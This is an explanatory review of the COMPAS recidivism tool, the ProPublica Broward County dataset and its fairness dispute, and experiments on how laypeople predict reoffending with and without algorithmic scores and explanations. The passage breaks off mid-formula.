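# Explanations of COMPAS recidivism scores: what experiments with laypeople show about accuracy, trust and fairness

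## What are COMPAS, its dataset and the experiments built on it?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Courts, jails, prisons and probation services in the United States use it. The company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, makes the software. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrest records of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Many researchers have since used these records to test mathematical definitions of fairness. Others show the records to members of the public, with a prediction and sometimes an explanation of it, and observe how people use the prediction and explanation.

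### The tool and its users

A COMPAS assessment has 137 questions. ProPublica reported that defendants answer some of them and official records supply the other answers. The software converts the answers into scores on a set of scales. The core version has 43 scales, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a study of a New Mexico jail. Some scales predict behaviour, such as general or violent recidivism (reoffending). Others identify needs that staff might address, such as drug treatment or schooling.

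Each score runs from 1 to 10. Agencies usually treat 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are deciles that rank a person against a comparison group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

The company, equivant, stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical 2018 journal article, that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions measure needs. Critics have often written as if all 137 answers were used in the prediction. For the violence scale, Severson lists five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. The company publishes which variables enter each scale but keeps their weights secret, so outsiders cannot recompute a score or say exactly why one defendant received a 7 and another a 4.

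Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, for quite different purposes. Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The jail that Severson studied uses it to assign housing. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), department staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, and the resulting risk level affects supervision, places on programmes and the response when someone breaks the terms of release. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by a defendant named Loomis that a sentencing judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it decide the sentence, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

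COMPAS has also changed since ProPublica studied it. Its vendor, equivant, now offers a shorter revision called COMPAS-R, which the company's *Risk Needs Assessments* page describes as adding up points in a transparent way. In its *Initial Classification COMPAS Business Process* (2024), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections tells prison staff to complete COMPAS-R assessments.

Court records from Broward County give some evidence of how the scores affected real sentences. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared over ten thousand records from before and after the county adopted the tool. Judges became less likely to confine people with low scores and more likely to confine people with high ones. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Other changes in the county's courts between the two periods may account for part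 of the result.

### What ProPublica collected

ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then looked up each person's criminal record by name and date of birth, which mismatched some records, and checked whether the person had been arrested again.

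In this dataset, "recidivism" means a new arrest within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing do not count. Crimes that did not lead to an arrest are also left out, but an arrest counts even if the person was innocent.

Most later work starts from a table with 7,214 rows, one for each defendant with two years of follow-up. It has 53 columns, according to *Predicting Crime*, a statistics tutorial that replicates the analysis. Researchers filter it in different ways. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, kept 5,278 Black and white defendants, whereas Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used 6,479 records. Experiments described as using "the COMPAS dataset" may therefore draw on somewhat different sets of defendants.

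### The dispute over fairness

*Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main article (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), opened with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record for misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle in the street and received a score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. The article argued that the two cases illustrated a pattern.

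The reporters treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong test. A judge who reads a score wants to know what it implies about the defendant, and by that measure the results were similar for both races. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Other critics of ProPublica checked each score separately and found that it corresponded to about the same risk in both groups, a property statisticians call calibration.

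Both sides' numbers were correct. The invented example below shows how this is possible, using two groups of 100 people each. The only assumption is that police re-arrest more people in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 50 | 40 |
| No new arrest | 50 | 60 |
| Higher-risk score, new arrest | 36 | 18 |
| Higher-risk score, no new arrest | 24 | 12 |
| Low score, new arrest | 14 | 22 |
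| Low score, no new arrest | 26 | 48 |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 36 of 60 = 60% | 18 of 30 = 60% |
| Share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score | 24 of 50 = 48% | 12 of 60 = 20% |
| Share of people with a new arrest who had a low score | 14 of 50 = 28% | 22 of 40 = 55% |

In both groups, a person with a higher-risk score has a 60% chance of a new arrest. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have received a higher-risk score. The tool gives more higher-risk scores in group A, so although 40% of these scores are wrong in both groups, group A has more false alarms (24 against 12). Group A also has fewer people who are not arrested again (50 against 60), so a larger share of them are false alarms.

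Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is no accident of the numbers. Write *p* for the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV for the share of higher-risk scores that prove right, FPR for the rate of false alarms among people with no new arrest, and FNR for the rate of misses among people with one. Then, for any tool and any group:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

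If PPV is equal in two groups and *p* is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal unless the tool never raises a false alarm. In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard had to fail ProPublica's. Likewise, a tool that met ProPublica's standard would fail Northpointe's. If someone adjusted the invented tool until both groups had a false alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 40%, a higher-risk score would be right 67% of the time in group A and 57% of the time in group B.

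Some critics objected that ProPublica used too low a threshold by counting medium scores as predictions of crime. Chouldechova found that the imbalance remained large when only scores of 8 and above counted. Equal false alarm rates matter most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, while an official who has to act on a score most needs it to mean the same thing for each group. The formula does not settle which standard to prefer, and Chouldechova treats that choice as a social and ethical one. The calculation also uses new arrests as the measure of reoffending, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference in *p* partly reflects policing.

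### The standard experiment

Nearly all the experiments with laypeople follow the same design. Researchers recruit adults through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and pay them a few dollars. Each participant reads a short profile of a real defendant from the dataset and predicts whether that person will reoffend within two years. The researchers randomly assign participants to see the profile alone, the profile with a bare score (a prediction without an explanation), or the profile with a prediction and an explanation. They know what happened to the defendant, so they can check every answer.

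Participants see only a short profile of each defendant, and never meet the defendant, hear a lawyer or read a case file. The profiles in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) gave sex, race, age, the degree of the charge (felony or misdemeanour), the number of prior crimes, and counts of juvenile felonies and misdemeanours. Other studies leave out race or add the wording of the charge.

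Alufaisan and colleagues ran a typical experiment with 300 people. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the other half guessed people's incomes from census records. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 50 real ones, in about 18 minutes. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and learned whether they had been right. The researchers balanced the cases so that "yes" and "no" were each correct half the time, which means random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

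Studies differ in when they show participants the software's prediction, and this limits what they can measure. Alufaisan and colleagues showed the prediction before participants answered, so they could see whether it changed the answers. Dodge and colleagues had 160 people judge six defendants each, and asked for the participant's own prediction first to make sure that people read the profile. Participants then saw the software's prediction and explanation, and said whether the software had been fair. This design can reveal a lot about people's opinions of the software, but it can't measure whether the software improved their predictions.

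The task can also differ between experiments. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants granted or denied parole. A parole decision combines a forecast with a view on how much risk is acceptable, so two people who agree on the forecast may still decide differently.

Most of these experiments show participants the output of a model that the researchers trained on the Broward records, here called a study model, rather than a COMPAS score. Researchers use study models because explanation methods need a model they can inspect or query at will, and COMPAS is closed. Dodge and colleagues used logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted facts, with age, race, charge degree, prior convictions and juvenile record as inputs. They included race deliberately so that participants would have a fairness problem to notice.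 Alufaisan and colleagues used a support vector machine, which draws a more flexible boundary between predicted reoffenders and the rest.

These models were right in 67% and 68% of cases, and COMPAS itself in 65%, according to ProPublica's table. But two models with similar accuracy can disagree about many individual defendants, and can reach the same prediction in different ways, so an explanation of a study's model is not evidence of how COMPAS works. Daish and colleagues used no trained model. They created the recommendations themselves, balancing them against the true outcomes, and filled the charts of "AI bias" with random numbers. That is a reasonable choice for studying how people react to advice. Dodge and colleagues stated that they were not studying the officials who use COMPAS, and that the criminal case served as a "probe" for judgments of fairness.

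### The kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a defendant is a 26-year-old man with a felony charge, three prior offences and no juvenile record. A study model gives him points for each fact and predicts reoffending if the total is above zero. His total is +0.4, so the prediction is "will reoffend". A participant might see any of the following.

| Kind of explanation | What the participant reads |
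|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Starting value −0.5; age 26, +0.6; three prior offences, +0.4; felony charge, +0.1; no juvenile record, −0.2 |
| Counterfactual | "If he had no prior offences, the prediction would be: will not reoffend." |
| Similar cases | "The records contain 50 people with the same profile. Of these, 31 reoffended." |
| Statistics on groups | "Reoffending rates: people under 30, 57%; people with one to three prior offences, 52%; people with a felony charge, 49%; people with no juvenile record, 43%." |
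| If-then rule | "If a person is under 30 and has three or more prior offences, the model predicts: will reoffend." |

All five explanations are true of the same prediction, but each gives the reader different information. The attribution shows how close the total was to zero. The counterfactual gives only one change that would have reversed the prediction. Only the similar cases show that 19 people just like this man did not reoffend. The group statistics describe the records but don't show how the model combines them. The rule shows that nothing else in the profile affects the prediction once its conditions hold, so this defendant would have received the same prediction with a misdemeanour charge.

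Researchers also distinguish global explanations, which describe how the model works overall, from local ones, which explain a single prediction. This distinction is separate from the categories in the table. The attribution above is local because it lists only this man's facts. Dodge and colleagues showed a global version, with rows of plus and minus signs for every age band and every other category, the same for each defendant. In a model that only adds up points, the local list is the part of the global list that applies to the person. More complex models have no such list, so researchers must estimate each fact's contribution.

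Most of these formats were not designed for courts. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) identified four of them in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* by reviewing technical proposals and European rules on automated decisions, and tested them on fictional cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Dodge and colleagues then wrote programs to generate the same four formats for Broward defendants. The if-then rule came from separate work on "anchors", the method Alufaisan and colleagues used.

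Readers can also misunderstand what a format is meant to convey. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that judges who saw counterfactuals for a different pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, could answer questions about their content but generally misread them as corrections to the defendant's profile. A reader who made the same mistake with the second row of the table would conclude that the man actually had no prior offences.

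### The measures

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right. Writers on COMPAS often confuse it with other figures. ProPublica's 61% is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of predicted reoffenders who did reoffend (PPV in the formula above). Its 63.6%, which Dodge and colleagues cite as overall accuracy, is a concordance score, which measures how often the tool ranks two defendants in the right order. Accuracy, computed from ProPublica's table, is the 65% given earlier. Someone who predicted "no new arrest" for every defendant in that table would be right 55% of the time, about ten percentage points less than COMPAS.

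The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were predicted to reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were predicted not to. All of these measures apply to participants' answers as well as to a model's. If participants wrongly predict reoffending for 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 30% of the white ones, their answers have a group gap of ten percentage points in the false positive rate, whatever the model predicted.

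Reliance is how far a person's answers follow the model's. The simplest measure is the rate of agreement, but this overstates the model's influence because people often reach the same answer independently. Studies that collect an answer both before and after the advice can count how often people switch. People use a model well when they follow it more often where it is right than where it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust.

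Stated trust, by contrast, comes from a questionnaire, and someone may report high trust in a model but overrule it, or report low trust and still follow it. Confidence differs from trust because studies usually ask how sure participants are of their own answer. Perceived fairness is also self-reported. Dodge and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "How the software made the prediction was fair". Participants could give a high rating to software with any false positive rate, because the rating records their opinion of its method.

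## How well do laypeople predict reoffending, alone and with a bare score?

To tell whether an explanation helps, researchers first need to know how well people predict reoffending without one. On the Broward records, laypeople who see only a short profile are right a little more than 60% of the time, slightly less often than COMPAS. Showing them the score without an explanation changes some of their answers, but they often keep their own answer when the score is more accurate.

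### Dressel and Farid's experiment

Earlier research had mostly found statistical prediction more accurate than human judgment. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College challenged this view in a 2018 journal article, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. Their article prompted equivant's *Official Response*.

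Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the table of 7,214 and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant judged 50 profiles that gave the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, according to Bansak's *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (2019), a comment that reanalysed their data. Participants answered yes or no to whether the defendant would reoffend, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Twenty of the 400 participants judged each defendant. A second group of 400 judged the same defendants with race added to the profiles.

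| Who or what made the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average participant, race not shown | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants, race not shown | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants, race shown | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |

Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. This holds for the participants' majority votes, which did not differ significantly from COMPAS in accuracy. The average individual was significantly less accurate than COMPAS, though only by about three percentage points.

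Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Much of this spread is probably luck, since we would expect 400 equally skilled people giving only 50 answers each to range from roughly 42% to 82%. Bansak, however, takes the spread as a warning against relying on any one person.

Voting corrects a mistake that only one person makes, because the other 19 outvote that person, but it can't correct mistakes that most participants share. Tan and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the 20 people who judged a defendant gave the same answer, which helps to explain why pooling added only five points.

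The participants' mistakes also resembled the tool's. Among defendants with no new arrest, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, both people and COMPAS had wrongly predicted reoffending for close to 40% of Black defendants and for fewer than 30% of white ones. Tan and colleagues recomputed the error rates on repeated random fifths of the 1,000 defendants. These samples are small, so the figures are rough:

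| | COMPAS | Majority vote, race not shown | Majority vote, race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 31% | 25% | 32% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40% | 50% | 41% |

A gap between the two groups therefore appeared even among participants who did not know the defendants' race. Chouldechova's formula shows that such a gap can arise without prejudice, because the two groups have different rates of new arrest.

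Showing race barely affected accuracy, and its effect on the gap between Black and white defendants is unclear. Tan and colleagues converted the votes into risk scores from 1 to 10. When participants saw race, the scores were about 0.14 higher for Black defendants and about 0.16 lower for white defendants. Yet the false positives in the table above moved in the opposite direction, with fewer for Black defendants and more for white defendants when race was shown. Different people took part in the two conditions, and differences this small could easily come from who happened to be in each.

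### Why people and COMPAS do about equally well

Tan and colleagues sorted the 1,000 cases by whether the majority vote and COMPAS were each correct, to see whether people and COMPAS were right about the same defendants.

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote right | 49.0% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote wrong | 16.2% | 18.9% |

People and COMPAS are both wrong about 19% of defendants. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be roughly 12%, so they tend to be wrong about the same defendants.

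They do so because both depend heavily on age and prior offences. Where both correctly predicted a new arrest, the defendants averaged 7.9 prior offences and were 30 years old on average. Where both correctly predicted none, the averages were 0.34 prior offences and about 41 years. Anyone who knows that young people with long records are arrested more often will get most of these cases right. The defendants whom both misjudged had no distinctive pattern of age or record. For example, nothing else in the profile of a 25-year-old with two prior offences shows whether that person will be arrested again.

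Dressel and Farid found further evidence that age and number of prior convictions account for most of the accuracy of these predictions. They built a formula from those two facts alone, and it matched the accuracy of COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Participants gave more weight than COMPAS to the number of prior offences and to whether the charge was a felony. They also predicted reoffending more often, so they were right about a larger share of the people who reoffended (68%, against 62% for COMPAS) and a smaller share of those who did not (64% against 69%).

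### Did the design favour the participants?

Several researchers and officials who work on risk assessment objected to the comparison. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) argued that the design gave laypeople an "edge" in two ways. The profiles contained almost nothing except facts that predict reoffending, whereas a real case file mixes those facts with family history, victim statements and much else. Participants also learned the outcome after each answer, a kind of training that judges almost never get. The critics noted that participants were paid $1, plus a $5 bonus for more than 65% accuracy, and suggested that some might have looked up the best predictors.

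Their objection to the majority vote is stronger than their suspicion about the bonus. A judge setting bail normally decides alone, so the tool should be compared with the 62% accuracy of individuals, which it exceeded.

Bansak objected to yes-or-no accuracy as a measure because courts use risk scores to distinguish degrees of risk. Bansak instead treated the share of participants who answered "yes" as the crowd's estimate of a defendant's risk, and compared it with estimates from two statistical models. The models were much better calibrated. The crowd's estimates were too often near 0% or 100%, and in five or six of the ten risk bands the crowd's result fell outside the range of results for the better model.

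But the share of participants who vote yes can differ greatly from the probability they have in mind. Suppose a defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest and all 20 participants estimate it perfectly. Since they may answer only yes or no, all 20 say yes, and the crowd's "estimate" becomes 100%. Bansak's analysis shows that counting votes is a poor way to make a risk score, but it doesn't test the participants' own probability estimates, which Dressel and Farid never asked for.

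Other samples have produced similar accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited people who said they had served on a jury. The 20 participants whose answers they kept judged 200 of the same defendants with 62.4% accuracy. Participants were right 65% of the time when they were very confident in a bail decision and 62% when they were not, so their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. They also differed greatly in how they acted on their own forecasts. One participant would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while another would have granted it to none.

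### When algorithms pull ahead

Lin, Jung and colleagues tested the objections about feedback and information in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They collected 50 predictions from each of 645 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants gave a probability on a 30-point scale instead of a yes or no, and earned more for accurate probabilities. The researchers varied three things.

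- **Feedback.** Some participants learned the outcome after each prediction and others did not.
- **The base rate**, meaning the share of people in a dataset who reoffend. In the 1,000 Broward cases, 48% had a new arrest of any kind, but only 11% had a new arrest for a violent crime. Two further datasets came from users of another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and had base rates of 29% and 9%.
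- **The amount of information.** For the LSI-R cases, some participants saw a short profile with age, sex and past arrests. Others saw a longer one that described ten risk factors, including work, friends and drinking.

On the original task, the researchers largely reproduced Dressel and Farid's result. The table gives accuracy for the two Broward tasks. For comparison, it also includes the researchers' own model, a logistic regression fitted to the facts that participants saw. Figures with feedback cover only each participant's last ten answers, to allow time for learning.

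| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Fitted model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Holsinger and colleagues had expected people to be much less accurate without feedback. Removing it lowered participants' accuracy by only two points for arrests of any kind, but by 23 points for violent arrests.

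The reason is the base rate. An accuracy of 60% means 40 errors in every 100 predictions. Only 11 in 100 defendants had a new violent arrest, so at most 11 of those errors can be misses and at least 29 must be false alarms. Participants predicted violence far too often, even though the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate. Those who received feedback saw their "yes" answers repeatedly turn out wrong and gradually gave fewer of them. When about half of all defendants reoffend, a person who doesn't know the base rate and answers "yes" about half the time is already close to it and has little to correct.

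For violent crime, in the last row of the table, COMPAS was no more accurate than someone who predicted "no" every time, although its scores still carry information about who is riskier. Accuracy can miss this information, so Lin and colleagues also examined how well people and models ranked defendants by risk.

With short profiles, participants ranked people by risk about as well as a model fitted to the same facts, but longer profiles improved the model's rankings and hardly improved the participants'. In the LSI-R dataset with the 9% base rate, the half of the group whom participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the fitted model contained 80%. In the other LSI-R dataset the gaps were smaller, with 57% for participants, 62% for the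 LSI-R and 66% for the model.

Participants failed to use the extra facts but were not confused by them, so their performance stayed about the same. A model can give each of 15 facts a suitable weight. All the added facts were relevant to risk, so the experiment did not test what happens when people must also ignore distracting material.

Algorithms clearly outperformed people when reoffending was rare and people had no feedback, or when there were many useful facts to combine. The usual COMPAS experiment has short profiles and a base rate near one half, so neither condition applies, and this limits how much any advice can help. A participant who is right 62% of the time and copies every answer from a study model that is right 68% of the time gains six percentage points. To raise accuracy by more than that, an explanation would have to help people recognise the model's mistakes.

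### What a bare score does to people's answers

People's answers may move towards a number simply because they have seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment*, tested for anchoring with the COMPAS dataset by showing participants different scores for the same defendants. Participants who saw higher scores rated the defendants as riskier, but seeing a score did not make participants more accurate.

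Someone who learns that a defendant scored 8 rather than 4 ought to raise their estimate of the risk, because the score is informative. Moving towards the score is a bias only if people go further than its accuracy justifies, or if the same people would have reached a different answer by forming their own view first. Vaccaro and Waldo's comparison shows that scores influence people's estimates, but it can't show how much they should.

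Other results suggest that people follow scores too little. In *Human decision making with machine assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi also used Broward defendants, and gave participants machine advice without an explanation. In one of their studies, participants learned the true outcome after each case. This did not make them follow the advice more often, even when most of the early advice was correct. In another, paying participants for correct answers or for avoiding a particular kind of error did not change how much they used the advice. They used it more only when they were paid to follow it.

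People's reluctance to defer to COMPAS need not be stubbornness, because case-by-case feedback gives them little reason to defer. According to Wang and colleagues, participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors were right 60.2% of the time, and COMPAS is right about 65% of the time. Over 50 cases, that difference is two or three extra correct answers, which few people would notice while also trying to judge the defendants.

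Scores may also influence judgments of Black and white defendants differently. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *Disparate Interactions*, using a federal dataset on felony defendants in large US counties rather than the COMPAS dataset. Participants on Mechanical Turk estimated the chance that a defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested before trial. Only some participants saw a risk score, so the researchers could measure how much it changed people's estimates.

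Participants who saw the score predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging the score's accuracy and their own. The score's influence depended on race, leading to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

In an invented example of how this could happen, two defendants, one Black and one white, have the same profile. Without a score, people estimate each defendant's risk at 40%, and the score for each is 50%. If seeing the score leads people to raise their estimate to 48% for the Black defendant but only 43% for the white one, they create a five-point gap that was in neither the score nor their original estimates. An audit of the score alone would miss this gap. The effect was found with a different dataset and a different prediction, so its size for COMPAS defendants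 is uncertain.

Most experiments test people one at a time, although juries and parole boards discuss cases together. In *Are two heads better than one in AI-assisted decision making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how groups and individuals judged defendants from the COMPAS dataset with a model's help. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Groups' accuracy was also more equal across races.

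Dressel and Farid's majority votes don't show how a real group would behave, because their 20 participants never communicated and one person's mistake could not spread to the others. When members of a discussion group all see the same prediction, they can talk each other into accepting it.

### Does it matter whether people see the score first?

If scores act as anchors, a simple precaution would be to make people commit to an answer before they see the score. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton compared this order with showing the score first. They recruited 531 laypeople on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 40 profiles from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, not the COMPAS dataset. The outcome to predict was a new arrest within three years.

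For the first 14 profiles, participants made predictions unaided and learned the outcomes. For the other 26, they also saw a prediction from a logistic regression model trained on tens of thousands of Pennsylvania cases. One group saw the prediction with the profile. The other group answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer.

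The researchers found no sign of anchoring, since people who saw the prediction first did not end up closer to it than people who had answered beforehand. This doesn't contradict Vaccaro and Waldo, who varied the score and not the order. Both results would occur if people gave the score about the same weight whenever they saw it. The finding suggests that COMPAS experiments can be compared even if they use different orders. But it comes from a single test on other data, and participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases, so it may not hold for people who think longer before answering.

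The same experiment revealed a problem with yes-or-no answers. Participants often predicted that a person would be rearrested even when they put the chance well below 50%. Someone who answers "yes" after estimating a 35% chance of reoffending may be acting cautiously, or may think 35% is too high a risk to take. Scoring that answer as a wrong forecast confuses how likely they think reoffending is with how much risk they will accept. This could also be why Dressel and Farid's participants raised more false alarms than COMPAS overall. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting probabilities and counting anything above 50% as a "yes".

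### Combining independent predictions

An alternative to giving people a model's advice is to collect both answers separately and then combine them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model assess the case independently. If their answers match, that answer stands, and otherwise a second person decides.

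The researchers took ten existing datasets in which people had made judgments both with and without a model's advice, and calculated how often the procedure would have been right for every possible pair of people. Only one dataset, from the Pennsylvania experiment, concerned crime. It contained 5,753 predictions by 271 of the participants who had answered before seeing the model's prediction. The model was right in 67% of the selected cases. The other datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos.

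The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average. The gain came from how people treat advice that contradicts them. When the model was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched to the model's answer only 34% of the time. A second person, who had not yet taken a position, sided with the model in 71% of such cases. People with advice did better when the model was wrong, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the model's error in only 47% of cases. But the models were right far more often than wrong, so the gain in the first case outweighed the loss in the second.

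Berger and colleagues also give formulas for the two methods. Let *h* be the accuracy of a person working alone and *m* the accuracy of the model, and suppose that their errors are unrelated. Then:

Accuracy with a second person = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The first term covers cases where person and model are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. For advice, let *a* be the share of correct advice that people adopt when it contradicts them, and *f* the share of incorrect advice:

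Accuracy with advice = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*ma*

With Dressel and Farid's figures of 62% for a person and 65% for COMPAS, the first formula gives 69%. The second formula gives 66% if people adopt 34% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice, the rates Berger and colleagues observed.

Real gains on the Broward records would probably be smaller, because the formulas assume unrelated errors, and people and COMPAS tend to misjudge the same defendants. In Tan and colleagues' data, the majority vote and COMPAS disagreed about 32% of defendants, and each was right about half the time in those cases. A further person would have to judge more than half of these cases correctly to improve on COMPAS alone, which is difficult because the defendants in them looked much like everyone else. Tan and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending in these cases. The best model,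 which used the profiles, the COMPAS scores and the participants' votes, ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the COMPAS scores reduced this only to 59%.

The procedure also requires more human work, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets. Some of its advantage may come from that second opinion rather than from keeping people and model apart. A comparison in which people with advice could also consult a colleague would separate the two explanations.

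## Does adding an explanation make lay predictions more accurate?

Adding an explanation to a prediction could make people more accurate by helping them accept predictions that rest on good reasons and overrule those that rest on bad ones. In experiments on the Broward records, explanations have had no detectable effect on accuracy. But these experiments could reliably detect only large effects, and research on other tasks suggests that the effect is usually small.

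### A prediction with and without a rule

The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues offers the clearest test, because some participants saw a prediction without an explanation. For each of the two tasks, predicting recidivism and predicting income, the researchers divided 150 people into three groups of 50. The first group saw only a profile, the second also saw a prediction, and the third saw the profile, a prediction and an if-then rule explaining it.

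Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the rules did not raise accuracy, make people follow the model more often or help more of them outperform it. On the recidivism task, no two groups differed significantly in accuracy, so even showing people the model's prediction without the rules produced no detectable gain. People without help were right 63.7% of the time, and the model was right in 69.2% of the cases they saw.

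In the income task, participants used facts such as education, occupation and working hours to guess whether a person earned more than $88,000 a year. The model was right in 84% of cases. In this task, by contrast, seeing the model's predictions made people significantly more accurate than having no help, with or without an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy. The abstract's conclusion that AI predictions tend to improve people's decisions rests on this task.

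Many participants may have paid little attention to the rules. People did not take measurably longer to answer when a rule was added. When asked how they had made their decisions, 80 of the 135 people who had seen predictions and gave a usable answer mentioned only the facts in the profile, 39 mentioned both the facts and the model, and 16 had mainly followed the model. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that information overload may have caused the result, but overloaded readers would probably have slowed down.

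The best predictor of a participant's accuracy was the model's accuracy on the 50 cases that participant happened to receive. More accurate predictions may have helped participants, or those participants may have had easier cases that they would have judged well without help, since people and models tend to be right about the same defendants. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it left out the group that saw no predictions.

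Fewer people beat the model when they saw an explanation, but this is weak evidence that explanations reduce accuracy. Ten of the 50 people who saw only the model's prediction were more accurate than the model on their own cases, compared with three of the 50 who also saw a rule. If rules made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so it may be chance. Beating the model is also a poor sign that someone used it well. Judging by the averages and the spread of scores, between a quarter and a third of people with no help would have beaten it by luck or skill. If an explanation led everyone to copy the model, average accuracy would rise, but nobody would beat the model.

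### How much a model of this quality can add

The two tasks differ in how much people could gain by following the model. On the recidivism task, the model was 69.2% accurate and people averaged 63.7%, so a person of average accuracy who copied every prediction would gain 5.5 percentage points.

A short formula shows how selectively people must follow the model to gain more than that. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its correct predictions that a person agrees with, and *w* the share of its wrong predictions that the person agrees with. When the only answers are yes and no, disagreeing with a wrong prediction is always right, so:

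Accuracy = *mc* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*)

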